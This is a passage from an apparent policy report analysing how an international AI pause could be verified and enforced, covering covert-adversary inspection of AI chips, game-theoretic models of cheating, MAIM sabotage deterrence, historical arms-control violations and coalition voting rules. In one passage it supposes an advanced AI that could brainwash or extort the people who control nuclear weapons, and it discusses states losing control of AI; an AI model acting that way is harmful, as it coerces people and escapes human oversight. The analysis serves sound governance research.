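Cryptographers use a similar idea to protect computer systems. They often design a system to withstand a malicious adversary, who will try any attack any number of times. Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell proposed a weaker opponent, the covert adversary, who will cheat only if the expected gain outweighs the risk of getting caught. A system can be secure enough against a covert adversary without making cheating impossible.

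*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) applies this model to AI chips. In the proposed system, devices on a data centre's network cables record what the chips send and receive. The state keeps the data and gives the inspector only short cryptographic fingerprints of it. The inspector later picks some fingerprints at random, and the state must put the matching data into a sealed computer that checks whether the work was allowed. The state can't rewrite the records afterwards, because it hands over the fingerprints before it knows which ones the inspector will pick.

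A covert adversary has to avoid detection every time it cheats. If the inspector checks one piece of work in a thousand, as in the earlier example, and recognises any forbidden piece it checks, the risk of detection reaches the three thresholds from the start of this section fairly quickly: 20% after 224 forbidden pieces, 50% after 693 and 99% after about 4,600. Even a state with very little to lose would therefore have to keep its forbidden work small. For this reason, Cankaya expects defending against a covert adversary to be far cheaper than defending against a malicious one.

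Cankaya acknowledges that a state could secretly build a copy of the monitoring system, test attacks on it, and use only those that work reliably. The state would still have to defeat every layer of the system at once, on every attempt. But, as with any shared flaw, a 30% chance that a state has found such an attack would limit the detection probability to 70%. That would be enough to deter cheating when *L* is *g* or more, but not when *L* is *g*/100.

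The model assumes that inspectors physically guard the monitored sites and that a failed check counts as evidence. Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on an investigation that determines whether each failure was due to error or malice, so that malfunctions can't be used as an excuse.

Above all, random checks deter only a state that wants to hide its violations. They would not stop one that expelled the inspectors and openly rushed to exceed the limits, though the expulsion would at least warn other states.

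## How long a monitored AI pause can deter cheating

The inspection games treat the gain from cheating and the time available to respond as fixed. Both could change in a long pause if companies kept building data centres, because a state that cheated in the third year would have far more computing power than one that cheated in the first. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out how long a pause between two rivals could last under these conditions. Gan proposes using the result to test deals like the one in *AI 2040*, a scenario Larsen co-wrote in which the United States and China pause AI development from 2035 to 2040.

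### A leader, a follower and four outcomes

In Gan's main example, one country leads the other by six months. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up the leader's methods. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so the last part of the gap closes slowly. Suppose the follower's own research runs at a constant speed *a*, and diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is *G* when the leader stops:

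months to catch up = ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) / δ

Gan's full version lets research speed up as AI improves, and sets its parameters so that the follower needs 12 months to catch up. Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first. The 12 months come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives two judgment-based estimates: the United States leads China by four to eight months, and China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

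Now suppose that both countries agree to pause. Each can comply or secretly advance, and its payoff depends on what the other does.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Gan builds these payoffs from invented values. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over advanced AI is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out successfully. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops AI and 40% if both do. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that breaks out.

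Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by advancing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1.0.

### What deters cheating, and what both sides will pay for

Monitoring reveals a secret advance at a rate of *m* findings per month. The response window *w* is the time a cheating follower needs to catch up, minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. If a finding arrives within the window, the leader restarts and both countries end up in the race worth 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because racing is better than waiting while the rival advances, which is worth only 0.6. If no finding arrives in time, the cheater gets 3.2. Complying is at least as good as cheating when:

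3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5

Solving for *m* gives the deterrence condition:

*m* ≥ ξ/*w*, where ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383

With a window of 12 months, *m* has to be at least 0.032 a month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret advance and would have only a 32% chance of finding it within the window. That chance is enough to deter a cheater who stands to gain 0.7 and lose 1.5, because the threshold *g*/(*g* + *L*) is then 0.7/2.2, or 32%. The five historical weapons programmes took an average of 7.2 years to be discovered, so inspectors would still have to be almost three times as fast.

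The countries also have to be willing to pay for the monitoring. Gan sets the cost to each at 27*m*, so the minimum level costs 0.86 and leaves a payoff of 1.64. That is better than racing, but neither country would pay more than 1.5, which is all it gains from cooperating. This is the participation condition:

*m* ≤ (2.5 − 1.0) / 27 ≈ 0.056

Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months (0.383/0.0556). Meeting Gan's conditions means that cooperation could last, but the two countries might still not choose it. A race remains a possible equilibrium because a country that expects its rival to cheat will cheat too.

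### The shrinking window

Neither country's AI improves while both comply, so the leader stays just as far ahead. But Gan assumes that each country's computing power doubles every six months, and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A cheater's research would therefore be twice as fast after one year of the pause and four times as fast after two.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings per month needed to deter | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Better than racing? |
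|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The catch-up time drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that, cooperation is no longer worthwhile. Inspectors could still deter cheating at month 24, but each country would lose 1.8 through monitoring to protect a gain of 1.5.

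A treaty with a fixed detection standard could fail without anyone noticing. An inspectorate that found every violation within ten months would be fast enough on the first day of the pause, but a year later, a follower that cheated would overtake the leader in less than ten months. Gan suggests tightening the standard over time or ending the pause earlier.

### What moves the date

Month 18.9 depends heavily on the inputs.

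| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation can't start |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
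| The follower's time to respond to a cheating leader also shrinks | 12.4 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

The pause in Gan's example lasts 36 months. By month 31.8, a cheater no longer has time to catch up before the pause ends, so the game no longer applies. Shared safety research helps deter cheating by lowering the risk of catastrophe under a mutual pause, from 10% to 6.8% in the example. This makes complying more valuable and cheating less tempting.

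Nearly equal rivals have much less time. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months because it relies on its own research rather than on diffusion, which fades. Deterring this follower from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible, but it would last only about five months by Gan's formula.

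If the two countries start with equally capable AI, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. The response window then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a decisive lead takes six months of full-speed progress, no agreement can start. If it takes 12 months, cooperation can last until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8.

These dates don't transfer directly to *AI 2040*. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a Forethought essay setting out Tom Davidson's criticism of the plan, says the world's computing power in that scenario grows only about 1.3- to 2-fold a year from 2034. In Gan's example it grows fourfold a year, or about ninefold by month 18.9. The same growth would take between three and nine and a half years at the scenario's rates, so deterrence might just last through a five-year pause. However, the scenario also makes AI research public and brings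 China much closer to the United States in computing power, which would shorten the time that deterrence lasts.

Forethought is more worried about growth in computing power before 2034. It estimates that computing power will rise about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033. In Gan's model, ten times the computing power makes research only 3.2 times as fast.

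Davidson proposes instead to freeze the growth of computing power first and let software improve slowly. In Gan's model the window shrinks only while computing power grows, so the freeze would stop it from shrinking. Davidson concedes two large drawbacks. The first is that adding chips is probably a safer way to improve AI than improving software, partly because large models can reason in text that people can read. The second is that better software would leak to covert projects.

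### Deterring a breakout and making sure that it fails

In Gan's example, a 32% chance of timely detection makes cheating unattractive. But if a country cheated anyway, it would have a 68% chance of success. A government that wants assurance, and not just deterrence, has to choose the highest chance of success β that it will tolerate. It then needs:

*m* ≥ ln(1/β) / *w*

To hold the chance of a successful breakout to 10%, the countries would need about 0.19 findings a month at the start of the pause, six times the rate needed to deter cheating. Monitoring at that rate would cost each country 5.2, more than three times its gain from cooperating. With the most monitoring they were willing to pay for, a breakout on the first day would still have a 51% chance of success. They could afford the 10% standard only if monitoring cost less than a third of what Gan assumes and the cost kept falling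 as the window shrank.

The 68% chance that a breakout succeeds matters only if some government attempts one, which none would if they all weighed their choices as the model assumes. But suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival will cheat whatever the odds. With just enough monitoring to deter a calculating state, the overall chance of a successful breakout is 6.8%, compared with 1% under the stricter standard. Nitze's test is much closer to the stricter standard, because it requires denying the violator the benefit of cheating. An agreement could therefore satisfy Gan's deterrence condition and still look unverifiable to a legislature that had to approve it.

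### How much depends on the assumptions

The results depend on the values of survival and control, and Gan says that no evidence guides them. If control over AI is worth 8 instead of 4, breakout becomes more tempting and the last month of cooperation moves from 18.9 to about 11. If control is worth only 2.5, a successful breakout is still worth slightly more than a mutual pause, but a race is worth 0.55 and waiting is worth 0.6, so a country that discovers cheating would rather wait. Its rival knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating and the agreement fails.

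The assumed risks of catastrophe also affect how long cooperation can last. Gan simulates AI development using the AI Futures Project's guess that a single country developing AI at full speed would face a 75% chance of catastrophe. In the simulation, a race between the two countries carries an 80% risk and a 36-month mutual pause carries a 2.3% risk, assuming that the first country to finish ends the danger from both. With these risks in the game, the leader would at first rather wait than join such a dangerous race. Its threat to race becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead, the threat is credible from the start, but avoiding a race is worth so much less that cooperation can last only until month 0.1. The 18.9-month figure therefore comes from payoffs that are unusually favourable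 to an agreement.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the game is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. A race to superintelligence could lead to war, loss of control or a domestic seizure of power, it argues, so a state would prefer to hold back if it believed its rival was holding back too. Gan's example puts the risk of catastrophe from a lone breakout at 20%. If the risk were above 34%, the game would become a trust dilemma, because cheating would be worth less than the 2.5 from a mutual pause. Monitoring would then be needed only to reassure each side that the other wasn't racing, not to remove a temptation to cheat. This depends on the risk that governments perceive, so a leader confident of controlling superintelligence would still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

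Gan also assumes that inspectors never make a false accusation. If there is instead a 5% chance that a false finding sets off a race between two honest countries, cooperation is worth slightly less compared with cheating, and the last month in which the pause deters cheating moves from 18.9 to about 13.5.

Another simplifying assumption is that inspectors are equally likely to find a secret advance in every month, including the first. If a new project left no detectable trace for three months, cooperation would end at about month 7, just as it would with a three-month delay in restarting. But inspectors may get better with practice, which would lengthen the agreement if practice also made each finding cheaper.

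The most doubtful assumption seems to be that a follower wins by overtaking a paused leader. Gan calculates that a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the leader after 12 months. But even if the leader paused for the full 36 months, it would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, in month 39.6. The follower would have nothing left to copy once it was ahead, and its own research would run at only 13% of the leader's pace. If all that matters is who builds such AI first, cheating gains the follower nothing. The model's estimate of the time needed to overtake therefore applies when a country could use a temporary lead straight away, for example to disable its rival's data centres.

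### Inspections that endanger the inspected state

Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses up, but leaves out the danger of letting a rival look inside. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this danger is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. The monitoring has to make detection likely enough that the first state complies. But it also must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better by attacking, or by building up its own forces to exploit what it has learned. If τ is the probability of detection, an agreement needs:

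lowest τ that deters cheating ≤ τ ≤ highest τ that is safe for the inspected state

No agreement is possible when the lowest effective level of monitoring is above the highest safe level. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed only whether the state was complying, some level of imperfect monitoring would always support a deal, however quickly the state could arm.

The two models differ mainly in what they assume about the monitoring budget, which is why this result seems to contradict Gan's clock. Coe and Vaynman treat that budget as negligible beside the costs of arming and war, while in Gan's example it consumes 57% of the gain from cooperating on the first day. Coe and Vaynman are probably closer to the truth about budgets, since CNAS's scheme for inspecting chips would cost around $11 million a year. But security concerns could still limit how long cooperation lasts. If neither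 country will allow inspections intrusive enough to produce more than 0.04 findings a month, the window has to be at least 9.6 months, and cooperation ends at about month 8 even if the monitoring is free.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of the agency that both hid weapons and guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. An inspector of AI data centres who treated every refusal as a sign of guilt could make the same mistake.

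Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Spies could count battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards. Civilian aircraft factories could switch quickly to bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors inside the factories. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had. AI chips are more like aircraft than battleships, because the same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model.

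Data centres also hold information a rival would want. Baker and colleagues list the trained models, the algorithms behind them and users' data. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) adds that inspectors who came only to count chips could learn about weaknesses in the hardware and about the site's security systems. A leak would be especially harmful in Gan's model, because if the follower's inspectors brought home the leader's methods, they could close the six-month gap that gives the leader time to respond.

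Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral third party could do the monitoring and report only whether a state complies. But both sides would have to trust that party, and the inspectors in Iraq worked for the United Nations. The INF negotiators found a technical solution for one Soviet missile factory, a sensor that could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The sealed computer in Cankaya's proposal would do a similar job for AI.

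## Whether penalties can deter when the prize is decisive strategic advantage

If a violator stands to lose as much as it could gain, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter it. A covert AI project may be a harder case, because it might win a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals. The argument that penalties would then be useless has three premises:

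1. A covert project could give a state a decisive strategic advantage.
2. Other states could not punish the holder of such an advantage.
3. No penalty they could impose beforehand would outweigh the prize.

If all three premises are true, the threat of punishment won't deter a state that weighs losses against gains. The third is easy to misread because a state would compare the penalty with the value of the prize multiplied by its chance of winning it. Even a huge prize may not be worth the risk if the odds are poor.

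### Could a covert project gain a decisive advantage?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how a small lead in AI could become a very large one through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research completely. Ten thousand copies of an AI researcher working at 100 times human speed would have the capacity of a million people, and even a tenfold speedup overall would fit a decade of progress into a year. The state in control of these systems could then invent weapons faster than its rivals could counter them. It might achieve "subnuclear dominance", which would let it overpower rivals without disabling their nuclear weapons, or a "strategic monopoly", which would upend the nuclear balance as well.

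Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that any country would get far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage. They argue that AI might keep improving without a sudden jump, as it did from 2022 to 2025, when by their estimate China was only about six months behind the United States, and that a rival could also steal the leader's models. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that during a recursion, a country could leap far ahead of rivals who had been only months behind.

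Both sides assume an open project in a leading country. A covert project that violated an agreement would have far fewer chips. A member of MIRI's technical governance team guesses that the equivalent of 10,000 to 500,000 H100 chips would escape monitoring. In the *AI 2040* scenario, a project with the equivalent of 500,000 H100s would need about 14 years to reach superintelligence.

The project would then have to turn its designs into weapons. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories and an army that has learned to use it. Building the factories and training the army would give other states more chances to notice. A covert project therefore seems unlikely to win a decisive advantage, but it might,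 especially if the agreement has halted all lawful projects or if software alone, such as a cyberweapon, would be enough.

### Could others still punish the winner?

Fearon mainly disputes the second premise. To escape retaliation from a nuclear-armed rival, a state would have to destroy the rival's weapons in a first strike or build a nearly perfect defence against them. He thinks advanced AI is unlikely to make either possible. A first strike depends on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse. An attacker with an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 200 warheads would have only a 13% chance of destroying them all.

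Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might find submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defence work. Fearon replies that the target would adapt by using decoys, cutting its command systems off from outside networks and finding other ways to deliver warheads. Russia, for example, developed a nuclear-powered torpedo partly because it worried about American missile defences. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort the people who control the weapons.

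This is a good argument that nuclear-armed states could avoid conquest, but they might still be unable to punish the winner. Fearon notes that the United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea but has never coerced it into giving up its nuclear programme. A nuclear-armed state with a large lead in AI would be at least as hard to coerce as North Korea. The second premise could therefore be roughly true even if AI never overcomes nuclear deterrence.

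What leaders believe may matter more than whether they are right. Karl Mueller makes this point in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warning that a state might attack because it wrongly thinks a rival is about to escape nuclear deterrence. The same mistake could tempt a state's leaders to cheat by starting a covert project, because they expect to be beyond punishment once it succeeds.

### How large the penalty would have to be

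Let *V* be the value of the prize, *s* the chance that an undetected project wins it, *L* the loss if others detect the project in time to stop it, and *p* the probability of such timely detection. Cheating pays when:

(1 − *p*)*sV* > *pL*

Deterrence therefore requires *p* to be at least *sV*/(*sV* + *L*). This is the basic threshold from the inspection games, with the gain *V* multiplied by the chance of success *s*.

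| Size of the prize | *s* = 50% | *s* = 5% | *s* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *V* = 1,000*L* | 99.8% | 98% | 91% |
| *V* = 100*L* | 98% | 83% | 50% |
| *V* = 10*L* | 83% | 33% | 9% |
| *V* = *L* | 33% | 5% | 1% |

If the prize is worth 1,000 times the loss, even a project with a 1% chance of success is worth trying unless others have at least a 91% chance of stopping it. To have a 91% chance of stopping the 289-day training run considered earlier, inspectors would have to find such projects within about three months on average, assuming that the response takes another two. A 98% chance would require finding them within two months on average, whereas the historical average is seven years.

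Nobody knows whether the prize is worth 1,000 times the loss, ten times the loss, or no more than the loss. A government that already feels secure may not value world domination highly. The loss could also be enormous if other states threatened war. If *L* were as large as *V*, a 5% chance of timely detection would be enough to deter a project with a 5% chance of success.

Few leaders would believe a threat of war against a nuclear power, but the threat can help deter a violation even if they think it unlikely to be carried out. Suppose a war would be as bad for the violator as the prize is good, and there is a 1% chance that the other side would carry out the threat. The detection probability needed to deter a project with a 5% chance of success is then 83%, compared with 98% if the penalty is sanctions that are certain to follow but a thousandth as harmful as the war. Fearon describes crises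 between nuclear powers as auctions in which each side bids by accepting more risk of escalation. The third premise is therefore weaker than it looks, although a state that makes such a threat runs the same risk of war.

### Losing control, and fearing that a rival will win

A state that builds a very powerful AI system might lose control of it. Suppose the chance of this is *c*, and that it would be as bad for the state as the prize is good. Suppose also that the state sees a chance *r* that a rival's covert project will otherwise win, which would be equally bad. Finishing first would prevent that. The value of a successful project is then:

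(1 − 2*c* + *r*)*V*

The table applies this to a prize of 1,000*L*.

| Chance of losing control (*c*) | Chance that a rival will win (*r*) | Detection needed if *s* = 5% | Detection needed if *s* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 98.0% | 91% |
| 10% | 0% | 97.6% | 89% |
| 40% | 0% | 91% | 67% |
| 50% | 0% | None | None |
| 0% | 20% | 98.4% | 92% |
| 50% | 20% | 91% | 67% |

The risk of losing control of the AI discourages cheating, but it makes little difference until the probability is close to 50%. Fear of a rival encourages cheating. It hardly changes the decision of a state that expects to control its AI, because that state is already very hard to deter, but it may make the project seem worthwhile to a state that would otherwise have thought it too dangerous.

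Hendrycks and colleagues expect officials to reason in the spirit of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They think governments might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. By contrast, before the first atomic test in 1945, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

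Monitoring therefore also helps by reassuring a state that its rival has no project. In the last row of the table, convincing the state that *r* is zero would remove the temptation completely, without any threat.

### Stopping the project instead of punishing it

In a 1961 article, Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked what a government should do once it had caught a violator. Roberts, in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes his complaint that the debate of the time put great stress on how to detect violations, yet "detecting violations is not enough." Iklé's 1960 RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, had argued that the risk of detection won't deter a state unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. The study considered four kinds of consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the political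 reaction of the injured country, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further.

The first two are weak against a state that expects to dominate everyone. Military measures can do more, because they can deny the state its prize. Other states might disable the covert project or take its chips, which would end the violation, or they might restart their own projects to restore the balance. If they could catch up quickly enough to cut the value of success from 1,000*L* to 10*L*, the detection probability needed to deter a project with a 5% chance of success would fall from 98% to 33%. But in Gan's model, the threat to restart is credible only if racing is better than waiting, and a government that signed the agreement because it feared losing control of AI may prefer to wait.

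States could also make the prize smaller in advance. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, drawing on the steps that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threatening preventive war. If a country's power grid, weapons and AI industry could survive an attack by a more advanced AI, a rival would have less to gain from a covert project. This would help even if inspectors missed the project, whereas other states can stop or match it only after inspectors find it.

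Because *L* is small when others merely stop a project, governments would probably want to combine denial with some punishment.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already close to deterring each other by denial. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that bids for dominance through AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished. The rivals would start with spying and covert sabotage. If those failed, they could escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

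To deter a dangerous project by threatening sabotage, rivals must be able to see it and disable it. Hendrycks and colleagues think they can, because advanced AI needs huge data centres that are visible from above and hard to protect. Putting one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify data centres, to build them far from cities, and to tell each other which actions would provoke which response. Inspections would help states distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

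These assumptions would fit a covert project badly. Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellite images can easily reveal undeclared data centres, but Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that they can reveal any but the largest hidden sites. MAIM seems better suited to deterring a state that openly breaks an agreement and races ahead in its known data centres. Random inspections can't prevent that, so the two approaches could complement each other.

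In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone. A state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well try. This is the problem of a small *L*. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if a state goes ahead, because the state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also doubt that a state would continue no matter what once it saw rivals escalating. They may be right, but then much of the deterrence comes from the threat of wider conflict rather than from the threat of sabotage alone.

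Sabotage might also fail to stop the project. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that developers could restore a saved copy of the model or shut down equipment before the damage spread. The Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI's analyst had seen, sabotage slowed AI development on both sides but never halted it. This criticism applies most to an open race, where a country can replace what it loses. If a treaty tracked every new chip, a covert project that lost 50,000 of its 100,000 hidden chips would have trouble replacing them, and its training run would take twice as long.

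The critics also ask what would trigger an attack. AI improves gradually, so a state could advance in small steps, none of which clearly justified a response. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a fully automated research programme would be a clear enough trigger, and that vague threats can also deter. No rival has taken down the American power grid, for example, although the United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would provoke nuclear retaliation. MIRI thinks such a programme could finish before anyone responded, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it taking months to years. MIRI would rather set the trigger earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. A treaty that limited chips or FLOP would provide such a trigger.

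Even with a clear trigger, a government might misread the evidence. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold writes that American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a cloud computing service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. They could also miss a better algorithm that needs few chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model in January 2025. Arnold fears that each side would feel pressure to attack first because it expected the other to.

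A very large prize makes this problem worse. Suppose a government believes that missing a real bid for dominance would be 99 times as harmful as attacking an innocent project. It should then attack whenever the probability of a real bid exceeds 1%. With the monitoring described earlier, one alarm would raise that probability from 1% to 14%, so the government would attack. In about six out of seven such cases, the project would be innocent. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but say that any race to superintelligence has this problem and that MAIM's inspections and agreed escalation steps would reduce it.

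Sabotage may itself be easy to deter. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might decide that American dominance was a smaller danger than nuclear war. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that MAIM never settles into an equilibrium, but every game with a finite number of players and options has at least one. As in the inspection games, that equilibrium may require both sides to act unpredictably, which would be alarming when one of the options is a missile strike.

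Delaney later put numbers on the dispute in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, estimating a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%. Delaney adds that the standoff could last only with good verification, because each side would otherwise feel pressure to break out first.

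### What governments did after detecting violations

MAIM has no track record, but governments have had to respond to many suspected weapons violations. To answer Iklé's question, the National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* examines four cases: German rearmament in breach of the Treaty of Versailles, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq and North Korea. The table includes three of these and adds more recent cases.

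| Case | First warning | Main response | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk | 1983 | The United States refused to conclude new strategic arms treaties until the radar was gone | 6 years until the Soviets gave in | The Soviet Union admitted the violation and dismantled the radar |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | 2013 at the latest | The United States left the INF Treaty | 6 years | Russia kept the missile |
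| North Korea's plutonium | 1992 | A deal to freeze production | 2 years | The freeze lasted eight years, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Iraq's Osirak reactor | Mid-1970s | Israel bombed it | About 5 years | The reactor never operated, but Iraq began enriching uranium in secret |
| Syria's reactor at al-Kibar | 2007 | Israel bombed it | 6 months | Syria did not rebuild it |
| Iran's enrichment plants | 2002 | Sanctions, the 2015 nuclear deal, then Israeli and American bombing | 4 years to UN sanctions, 23 to the bombing | The bombing badly damaged the plants but left Iran's enriched uranium unaccounted for |

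Osirak is a special case because Iraq had bought the reactor openly from France and the IAEA was inspecting it. Israel acted on what it suspected Iraq would do with the reactor later.

None of these responses came within the two months that the earlier calculations allowed for stopping a covert training run. Washington could keep up diplomatic pressure over the Krasnoyarsk radar for years because the radar was unfinished and did little military harm. The nuclear programmes moved slowly, which also gave governments time to argue. Governments might move faster against an AI project that was months from completion, but they have had little practice at it.

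The record is also discouraging about force between nuclear powers. The three countries that suffered airstrikes had no nuclear weapons. Against the Soviet Union and Russia, the United States relied on diplomacy and finally left a treaty. Leaving restored the balance in Iklé's sense, since the United States could then build missiles of the same range and tested one within weeks, but Russia kept its missile. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided not to, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

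North Korea is the closest example of the second premise. In 1992, 14 years before its first nuclear test, inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. That left time to respond, and a 1994 deal stopped plutonium production for a while. North Korea was already hard to attack because its artillery could reach Seoul. Since 2006 it has also had nuclear weapons, and sanctions have not persuaded it to give them up.

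The bombing campaigns caused delays, but it is often unclear how long they were. In June 2025, an early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes on Iran had set its nuclear programme back by a few months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. Just before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, or more than ten significant quantities. For months afterwards, inspectors could not verify where it was. Similarly, a state enforcing an AI agreement might bomb a secret data centre without knowing whether the trained model had already been copied to another site, and destroying chips is less useful once training is finished.

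### Whether a group of states would respond

Under most proposals for an AI agreement, its members would enforce it together. The UN Security Council can authorise sanctions or force, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so it could do little about a violation by either. In a Carnegie Endowment debate on abolishing nuclear weapons, the former Mexican president Ernesto Zedillo argued that without reform of the veto, abolition would reach "a dead end". The retired Indian general V. R. Raghavan thought India was unlikely to see any benefit in joining a coalition of enforcers.

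Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a veto could not stop UN sanctions from returning. Any participant could report a serious breach, and sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. France, Germany and Britain reported a breach in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. An AI agreement could copy this procedure, which is quick once started. But Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019, and Russia and China refused to recognise the renewed sanctions.

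Members of a smaller coalition would need their own rule for deciding when to act. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, models a coalition that votes on whether to retaliate. One example has four members, each with a 75% chance of voting to respond to a real attack and a 10% chance of voting to respond to a false alarm. If they vote independently, the results are:

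| Votes needed | Chance of responding to a real attack | Chance of responding to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | Over 99% | 34% |
| 2 of 4 | 95% | 5% |
| 3 of 4 | 74% | 0.4% |
| 4 of 4 | 32% | 0.01% |

Requiring unanimity, as NATO does, would make false retaliation very rare but leave most attacks unanswered. Aambø finds that requiring two votes out of four usually works best. Under that rule, the chance of responding averages 92% for a real attack and 12% for a false alarm across 13 sets of assumptions about the members.

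A 92% chance of retaliation deters an attacker whose expected gain is up to about 11.5 times its loss from retaliation, *L*. If a covert project has a prize of 1,000*L* and a 1% chance of success, its expected gain is 10*L*, and this coalition could just deter it. At a 5% chance of success, the expected gain is 50*L*, and the coalition could not. Aambø's model also omits the chance that inspectors miss the violation. If they have a 90% chance of detecting it in time, the overall chance of a response falls to 83%, which deters only expected gains of up to 4.8*L*.

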